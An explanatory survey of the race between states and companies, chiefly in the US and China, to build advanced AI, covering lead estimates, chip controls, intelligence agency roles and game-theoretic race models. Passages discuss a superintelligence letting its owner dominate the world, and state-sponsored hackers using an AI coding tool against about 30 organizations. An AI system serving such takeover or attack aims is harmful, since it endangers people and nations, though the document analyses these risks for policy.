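# The race between states, intelligence agencies and companies to build advanced AI first

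## What the race is and who takes part

The AI race is a competition to build the most capable artificial intelligence before anyone else does. The competitors are mostly companies, the strongest of them in the United States and China, but both countries' governments have a growing stake in the result. Governments fund developers, protect them, and sometimes restrain them. They also try to slow the other side, for instance by denying it advanced computer chips. Supporters and critics of such efforts disagree about who would finish first if a state held one competitor back. The worry is that the winner would be a less careful competitor, one that would accept a higher chance of disaster in order to finish sooner.

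### What the racers are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans, though definitions vary slightly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, defines it as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks.

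Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. Official usage blurs the term with AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) describes AGI as a system that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most researchers would call superintelligence. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). For now the new name carries the old legal definition of AI, as Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* explains. An American official who talks about super intelligence may therefore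 mean any AI, though the word keeps its older sense outside government documents.

A frontier developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI models of its time. Its lead is how far ahead it is of the next project, usually given in months. Evaluators often estimate a lead by how long ago the leader released a model as good as the follower's current best.

A lead of a few months could matter if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build better ones still. Rendall and colleagues describe how this could speed up progress into an "intelligence explosion", in which a small head start could become an enormous gap in ability. They think the work that AI coding agents now do for AI engineers is arguably an early stage of this process. They also report the skeptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, which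 take time. Much of the disagreement about the race is over whether progress will speed up in this way, since a three-month lead matters far less if progress stays gradual.

### Who is racing, and what each could win

Companies compete for commercial gain. Abraham and colleagues list access to new markets and influence over technical standards among the advantages of finishing first. They cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three frontier labs in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Stopping one Chinese lab to delay progress would therefore leave many others running.

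Governments hope that building advanced AI first will bring them diplomatic leverage and military advantage, but how much of either is disputed. Some writers think a state with superintelligence could dominate the world. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers. He argues that AGI will give no state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or a perfect defense against them, so even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the country that finishes second also benefits, because it can adopt the technology once the other has developed it. The gain from being first is therefore the difference between the payoffs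 for first and second place, which may be much smaller than the whole value of AGI.

Intelligence agencies have a narrower interest. A more capable model can sift more intercepted material, and one that finds software flaws well can help an agency break into foreign networks or defend its own. Being first would give an agency a period in which its opponents had nothing comparable.

Smaller states and private groups are unlikely to build advanced AI first on their own. By the research group Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. But smaller states and groups can use the open-weight models that many developers publish, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a delay that may matter little to a group that wants a weapon. Fearon argues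 that AGI could help individuals and non-state groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons or run mass campaigns of subversion, and considers this a greater danger than war between great powers.

So the race has more than one goal. The security scholars Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, cited in the same collection, count five separate races between the United States and China alone.

### What an intelligence agency can do

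An agency can take part in six ways, most of which already appear in American policy. The main document is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

- It can estimate a rival's progress. The plan calls on the intelligence agencies to collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier projects, together with the Energy Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for testing AI models.
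- It can steal a rival's models or methods. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who believe that espionage could make any advantage short-lived.
- It can protect developers at home from the same treatment. The plan has security and intelligence officials working with American companies against hackers and disloyal insiders.
- It can sabotage a foreign project. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection on the AGI race, warns that cyberattacks, physical sabotage and even assassinations might stay covert, which would leave the victim unsure whom to punish.
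- It can use the technology itself. The plan proposes data centers for military and intelligence work that could withstand the most capable state attackers.
- It can coordinate policy. In October 2026 Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to bring the government's AI efforts together.

American agencies also assess domestic AI models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order issued on June 2, makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump wrote into the order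 that it creates no power to require a license for new models.

### Two kinds of delay

A state can try to delay a rival by slowing a foreign project. In the fall of 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has pushed back its releases as a result, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

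Delay at home is action that slows a state's own developers, such as regulation, a pause or an order to withdraw a model. The clearest American case came ten days after the June order that had ruled out licensing. On June 12 the government told the developer Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. Japan Today's *U.S. order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* reported that the company could not tell users apart by nationality, and called such a ban on a domestic company's model unprecedented. In the same article, the researcher Gary Marcus said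 the administration had tripped America's own effort from behind. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls at the end of the month and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

Slowing a rival lengthens a state's lead, at least for a while, but a third project, less careful than either, may overtake the slowed one. Slowing developers at home uses up the lead, which may benefit the rival the state fears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. On this reasoning, a country can gain time for caution at home by first slowing its rival. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, heard this argument from several people in Washington, but none had a clear answer when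 Qian asked how large a lead would be enough.

The June order only partly fits this description. It applied only to Anthropic, so the company's American competitors stood to gain at least as much as any Chinese developer. It also restricted the use of two finished models. It did not forbid Anthropic to train the next one, although the ban on foreign employees could have slowed that work.

### How the race became a matter of state

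The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is an early source for the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first, whether a state or a private group, could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues cite it among the works that make this argument. By June 2024 the idea had become an argument about national strategy. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays, including one titled "The free world must prevail".

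That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program", modeled on the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress had set up the Commission in 2000 to study the security side of trade with China, and this was the first recommendation in its report. Leading AI, cloud and data center companies would get multiyear government contracts, and their supplies would get a priority rating normally associated with urgent defense programs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They also proposed a task force, with members from the intelligence agencies, to find ways of limiting China's access to advanced technology.

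The Action Plan of July 2025 made the race official policy, but described it as a contest of size and reach, which a country could win without being first to AGI. In the plan's opening lines, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments from its researchers, the administration predicted that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The plan also left the lead to private companies. A majority of its 103 recommendations had made progress by late August 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

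In November 2025, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) returned to the Manhattan Project comparison, though to describe a national effort to speed up science with AI. A month later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump argued that excessive regulation by individual US states would stop US companies from winning a race against "adversaries". China may not see the same race. Rendall and colleagues judge that it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

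### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic has the strongest public model. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first with 65 points on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between the two.

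It is harder to convert those 18 points into months. In Epoch AI's longer record, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Two government bodies have tested more recent models and reached different estimates. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind. For most of 2025, the institute's estimate had been six to ten months. CAISI tested the same DeepSeek model, placed it about eight months behind, and said the gap was widening. But The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's index showed the gap holding fairly steady. Precise figures deserve caution, since two competent evaluators differed by a month or more on the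 same published model.

The measured US lead depends on the test, though some reports suggest it has almost gone. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence analysts that uses a single benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash got 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gives a gap of 28 percent. A gap in scores doesn't show how far behind a model is in time, and two models can score alike on one test while differing a good deal on harder work.

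The most recent signs favor the Americans. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap for open-weight models, and expects it to reach as much as nine months. Chinese developers are losing access to rented chips, and American companies are getting better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic has since released the stronger Fable 5.2. An American lead of six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate for December 2026, but it covers only models that outsiders can test and would miss a better one that a company or government was keeping secret.

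## How delaying one competitor can let a less careful one win

If a delay caused American developers to lose their lead and a less careful project finished first, the delay would have raised the risk its supporters hoped to lower.

People who want to slow AI down have faced this objection since at least 2022, when AI Impacts' essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarized the blogger Scott Alexander's version, that a safety movement would mostly slow progress in the United States while people elsewhere would go fast. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, thought slowdowns would probably penalize the most safety-conscious developers, even within one country. For example, if the public demanded limits on computing power, the limits might bind companies that have AGI safety teams but miss companies that dismiss talk of AGI and say they only build powerful tools.

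In February 2026 Anthropic included this argument in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version moves away from the company's earlier commitment to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The argument benefits Anthropic by giving it a reason to keep going, but it could still be correct.

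### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning is this:

1. The chance of disaster depends mainly on how careful the first project to finish is.
2. At least one project close behind the leader is less careful.
3. The delay slows the careful project more than the less careful one.
4. The delay is longer than the careful project's lead.
5. Once in front, the less careful project does not become careful enough to make up the difference.

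If all five hold, the delay makes disaster more likely.

A delay at home lets a less careful competitor win only if all of these conditions hold. The third is easy to accept because a country's laws stop at its border, although foreign developers that rely on distillation from American models would slow down somewhat if the Americans did. The fourth depends on the length of the delay and the size of the lead. The June 2026 order kept Anthropic's best models off the market for under three weeks, which could not have used up a lead of six months or more, but a year's pause could.

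The argument is harder to apply when the leader slows the project in second place, because the same project still wins. It does apply when the slowed project would otherwise have won. If a state that is behind sabotages the leader, for example, a third project less careful than both may benefit. To argue against chip controls imposed by the leading country, critics need a different premise, which researchers have tried to test by experiment: that a project will give up safety to recover lost ground. The five premises therefore make a stronger case against slowing one's own leading developers, or sabotaging someone else's, than against a leader trying to slow its pursuers.

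### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work on such races builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

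Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How much it values a rival's success depends on its enmity, a number between 0 and 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that at an enmity of 0.4, a team regards a rival's victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, so the rival's success is still worth 0.6 to it. At an enmity of 1, a team regards losing to a rival as just as bad as a disaster.

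Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.7. Winning would be worth about 0.7 to the runner-up and losing only 0.5, so it would cut its precautions and win. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its own safety level, but only to 0.6. The runner-up would then need a safety level below 0.3 to win, which would make victory worth less than 0.3, while losing would be worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. The runner-up has nothing to gain from cutting its precautions to win, and the race settles with a 40 percent risk of disaster.

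In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 gives complete safety at an enmity of 0.3 or less, but safety of only 0.3 at an enmity of 1, where the risk is 70 percent. Slowing the runner-up therefore makes the winner safer, while slowing the leader makes the winner less safe, even if the delay is too short to change who wins.

That last result does not depend on the second premise. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same values and the same enmity, so no team is inherently careless, and a close race is enough to make a careful team take fewer precautions. Weaker teams are less careful in another version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability. A team's safety then rises in proportion to its capability, because a strong team expects to win anyway, while a weak one can win only by taking risks.

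Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With more of them, the best two are likely to be closer together. The 2013 formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1 and capability ranges from 0 to 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

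Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to take risks. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

A newer model also finds that the risk rises with the number of competitors. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making models more capable. Two racing labs put in 11 percent, three put in 50 percent, and four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows. The risk of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75 percent figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures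 Project, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size. Labs speed up as competitors are added because a fast lab can take the prize from more rivals, and because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates.

When a single lab holds back in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that the same limit would bring if it bound everyone. This supports a weaker claim than the five premises do, because one lab's restraint achieves little in the model but does not generally make matters worse. With three labs, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the winner's prize is less than three times what every surviving lab keeps, and by slowing down if it is more. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times as large.

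### What knowledge of rivals does to the risk

The table's rows show the oddest result of the 2013 paper, which is that the danger rises as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this the "curse of too much information". A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but it can then win only if all the others are weak too, which seldom happens when capability varies widely. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often.

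Espionage that reveals a rival's progress moves a race from the middle row of the table toward the bottom row. The model implies that the world may be safer if spying fails between bitter rivals, who are also the most likely to spy on each other. Milder rivals can benefit from knowing each other's progress. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of only 0.5, which makes cutting corners matter more than skill, this knowledge lowers the risk from 78 percent to 67 percent.

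But this is only a loose guide to real espionage. When capabilities are public in the model, all teams have the same information, whereas a spy's report is secret and may reach only one side. The 2013 paper does not cover that case. A government that wrongly believes its rival is close will also cut safety needlessly, and a good spy could correct the mistake. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one.

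*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the result by adding luck. In the 2013 model, the best score always wins. In the newer model, two states compete, and a better performance only improves the odds of winning, by an amount the paper calls decisiveness. When the states learn how far apart they are, they compete less if the gap is large and cut safety sharply if it is small.

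The second effect is larger only when small leads settle the race. In the main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. At a decisiveness of 6, a competitor whose performance lead equals a tenth of the whole safety scale wins about 65 percent of the time. For AI, the value of spying on a rival's progress therefore depends partly on whether a few months' lead would decide the outcome, which is also what the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about.

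The effect of good intelligence may change during a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 American scientists could forecast the remaining time fairly accurately, and a lead mattered much more. If AI follows this pattern, good intelligence would calm the race early on and make it more dangerous near the end.

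Two Cold War cases illustrate how information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly because it believed it was behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better intelligence might have prevented much of that buildup. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, sped up the race by showing the Americans that a close rival was ahead, and they put up their own satellite four months later. These cases don't test the theory. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and the missile buildup was not mainly a matter of skipped safety checks.

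Knowledge looks even more beneficial when competitors can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, self-interest leads them to advance only as fast as the threshold rises. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. Both firms would then prefer to go slowly, but neither can ensure this by slowing down alone, because the other may keep racing.

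The threat that cheating will restart the race keeps such restraint going. Fudenberg and Koh therefore ask what happens if a firm's newest models stay hidden for some months before release. A longer delay in finding out lets a cheat build a bigger lead, and in part of the middle range restraint collapses once the delay passes a certain length. Spying that shortened this delay would help. The 2013 model can't capture this benefit, because its teams choose their safety once and can't respond afterward. So knowledge of a rival can be harmful when the two sides are only competing, but useful when they have some understanding to keep. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

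A follower that steals the leader's methods, rather than just learning its position, narrows the lead and leaves the leader less time to spend on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. If every lab could steal everything from every other, the result might be better. Gan finds that if all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together. Real espionage is slower and less complete, so a lab that rushed would still gain a head start.

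### Three projects and a twelve-month delay

An invented example shows how much the effect of a delay depends on which project is delayed. Projects A, B and C would finish in 24, 30 and 33 months. Without extra time for safety, their risks of disaster would be 20, 40 and 60 percent. Whichever project is ahead spends its whole lead over the next one on safety, and every six months of this halves its risk. This resembles the 2013 model at maximum enmity, where the leader's safety equals its lead.

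With no interference, A is six months ahead of B. It spends them on safety and halves its risk to 10 percent. For other leads, the risk is the winner's starting risk multiplied by ½ to the power of the lead in months divided by six. A delay of 12 months has these effects:

| Projects delayed | Winner | Months spent on safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 6 | 10% |
| C | A | 6 | 10% |
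| B | A | 9 | 7% |
| B and C | A | 18 | 2.5% |
| A | B | 3 | 28% |
| A and B | C | 3 | 42% |
| All, extra time unused | A | 6 | 10% |
| All, extra time spent on safety | A | 18 | 2.5% |

Delaying B by twelve months gives A only three more months, which may be less than the sponsors of the delay expect. B now finishes at 42 months, but C finishes at 33 and becomes A's nearest rival. A three-month delay to B would have helped A as much. To gain the full twelve months, A's government would have to slow C as well. C is the most dangerous of the three projects, but delaying it alone would give A no extra time because B still limits how long A can wait.

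Delaying A nearly triples the risk, for two reasons. First, B leads C by only three months, so it has less time for safety than A had. This would raise the risk from 10 percent to 14 percent even if B were as careful as A. Second, B has lower safety standards, which double the risk from 14 percent to 28 percent.

A shorter delay to A gives quite different results. If a regulator makes A spend three months on safety, A finishes at 27 months with three months of its lead left, spends those on safety too, and ends up with the same 10 percent risk. The rule makes no difference, because A was going to spend that time on safety anyway. If A had been planning to rush, a rule that made it use all six months would have cut the risk from 20 percent to 10. If the delay is longer than six months, B wins with hardly any lead over A, and the risk jumps to almost 40 percent. It falls to 28 percent and stays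 there once A has lost nine months or more and C becomes the runner-up. A delay at home can therefore be worthwhile up to the length of the lead, provided that the government knows how long the lead is.

Slowing A and B together gives the worst result. An agreement between the two leading powers would do this if it left out a less careful third country close behind. The result depends heavily on how far behind C is. If C needed 44 months instead of 33, it would still finish last after the other two had paused for a year, and A would win. No smaller country is currently as close as C is in this example, so this danger is less pressing than one might think from the 42 percent.

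A one-year delay to all three projects doesn't change the order in which they finish, and its effect on risk depends on how they use the time. If they spend it on safety, A has 18 months for that work in total, and its risk falls to 2.5 percent. If they do the same work a year later, the risk stays the same.

### What the example leaves out

The numbers are made up, and their size depends most on how quickly extra time reduces the risk. If halving the risk took 12 months instead of six, the risk would be 14 percent with no interference, 12 percent with a delay to B and 34 percent with a delay to A. The order would be the same, but slowing B would hardly be worth the effort.

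In the example, the finishing dates are certain and A knows exactly how far ahead it is. In a real race, B might have a breakthrough and win from behind. Delaying B or C would then lower the risk in a way the example leaves out. A might also misjudge its lead. If it believed its lead was three months when it was six, it would stop its safety work early and leave a risk of 14 percent. Even the best public estimates of the American lead over China differ by months.

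The projects in the example also never react to each other. A project that has lost a year might cut its precautions to make up the time, and one that sees a competitor stumble might relax or speed up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before it uses a risky technology, as long as the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the model as also finding that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high. This is the opposite of the 2013 result, in which a larger lead always makes the winner safer, and it suggests that slowing a bitter enemy could increase the risk. The example also doesn't let a state stop altogether, which is the central choice in two-state models such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

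A delay may also be shorter than it looks. Chips and data centers keep accumulating while research slows, so a project has more computing power when it resumes. In Gan's model, a lab that halves the share of computing power it gives to research takes 22 months to finish instead of 18.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers can work faster by ignoring safety, at some risk of a setback. When the goal is close, those who ignore safety tend to win unless that risk is high. If skipping precautions makes development one and a half times as fast, rules improve the outcome only when the chance of a setback is between about 33 and 78 percent. Below that range everyone gains from going fast, and above it developers are careful without rules. These thresholds assume that the rules reach every developer in the race, which no national regulator can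 ensure.

In the example, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, the losers' dangerous experiments could cause one too, as could an accident before anyone finishes. If these risks were included, slowing B and C would be worth more than the table shows, because it would postpone their risky experiments as well as lengthen A's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the less both states invest in safety, since each keeps less of the benefit of its own caution.

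Finally, the table counts only disasters, but governments also care who wins. In the example, A has a 90 percent chance of succeeding safely if left alone. If B's government sabotages A, B has a 72 percent chance of doing so itself, and the risk to everyone, including B's own citizens, almost triples. Under the 2013 payoffs, B's government still gains from the sabotage if it regards A's victory as more than about a fifth as bad as a disaster.

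## The case for staying ahead and slowing the rival

Many people who fear a careless winner conclude that the United States and its allies should slow China's AI projects while continuing their own. They argue that if a democracy builds superintelligence first, no dictatorship can use it to dominate other countries, and that a democracy with a large lead has time to make its systems safe. On this view, both are reasons to support chip controls and oppose a pause at home.

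### Aschenbrenner's argument of 2024

Aschenbrenner gave an early and influential version of the case in *Situational Awareness*, his essay series of June 2024. He begins with the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition defeated Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner credits the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligence packs a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks the leading country could even find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, though Fearon denies this.

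A dictator with that advantage could also become impossible to remove, because robots that always obey could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse orders or join a coup. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracies because they let people correct their mistakes, not because their values are better. He says he doesn't know what the right values are.

His safety argument is close to that of the 2013 model, in which a larger lead makes the winner safer. Developers may need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to keeping it under control. A project two years ahead can use part of its lead for this and still finish first, but a project two months ahead has no margin to do so.

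Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower had thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building some more gained little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a side that cheated could win outright. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference.

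Leopold Aschenbrenner did support one kind of delay at home. In his essay on security in *Situational Awareness*, he argues that every American lab should protect its secrets properly, even if this slows research by 10 percent. A lab that did so alone would lose ground to its competitors. If they all did it, the country would keep most of its edge, which China could otherwise steal entirely.

Aschenbrenner doubted that a chip shortage would stop China, because Chinese factories could already make chips he considered good enough, and China could build power plants much faster than the United States. He thought stealing algorithms was the most likely way for China to keep up. Later advocates changed this part of the argument by putting chips first.

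### How Anthropic turned the argument into policy

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control. He based this on a comparison of the two countries' resources for building frontier AI. In 2024 China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States. It also has a deep pool of engineers and more than twice the manufacturing base. It lags badly only in chips. The best American designs were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity.

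Chhabra asked for four things:

- strict limits on chip exports, including chips somewhat below the best, such as Nvidia's H200
- tighter limits on chipmaking machines, which he considered the most durable source of leverage because they give a country years of production
- an end to remote access, through which Chinese companies rent chips abroad and use American models
- voluntary standards for trusted AI, agreed with allies

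As an example of the threat, he also cited hackers whom Anthropic caught in September 2025 using its coding tool against about 30 organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

Five months after the testimony, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out two possible futures. In the good one, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Democracies use that time to set rules for AI and repair weaknesses in their computer networks. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, China puts them to use faster, and its cheap data centers spread through poorer countries.

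The second future looks much like the present, since Anthropic estimated in the same paper that American models were then "at least several months ahead". Anthropic is therefore warning about what would happen if that gap persisted while AI became far more powerful. With a Chinese competitor so close, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with China, but like Aschenbrenner it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. Unlike him, it denies that the race has a finish line after which one side has won for good.

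### Who gains from the controls

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies. Curbs on distillation protect its products from imitation, and limits on Chinese developers weaken its cheapest competitors. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek report in Spanish, describes a test of several models in which building the same website for an imaginary coffee shop cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Polsia, a San Francisco startup, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking trillion-dollar valuations on the stock market while American AI companies warned about China's rise. Those warnings have raised the possibility that the Trump administration will ban Chinese models.

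Chhabra answered this suspicion in his testimony by noting that in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China or other restricted countries. He said this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest". Giving up those customers is some evidence of sincerity. But Chhabra also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole industry, which would keep competitors from taking those customers. And Anthropic buys chips rather than selling them, so chipmakers would bear most of the cost of export controls. Anthropic's factual claims are better checked against estimates from people who don't sell AI models.

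### Kreps's case for moving faster

In her chapter of a collection written with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for not slowing down. She argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. A state that is unsure of a rival's strength assumes the worst and builds up its own, which alarms the rival. Such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI could be worse, because a state can count missiles more easily than it can judge progress hidden in code and private data centers.

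Faster development would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI, once it exists, to help by simulating how an opponent would react to sanctions or a blockade. If rival governments ran similar simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

Her argument assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the amount of computing power that developers use. She acknowledges that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Developers already have reasons to hide their progress, and those trying to protect a lead usually will. The evaluator METR spent weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove information that "could accelerate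 other AI developers".

Kreps therefore only partly supports a policy of staying ahead. Her reasoning supports moving fast, but it also supports letting China see how far the United States has got, and slowing China would keep it in the uncertain period longer. She also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects, moving fast can shorten the uncertain period by much less, and there is little time to build shared simulations.

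### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates from mid-2026 put the American lead at three to seven months. The argument over its size was fiercest in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Until then, American officials and AI leaders had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding, which produces what users see. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

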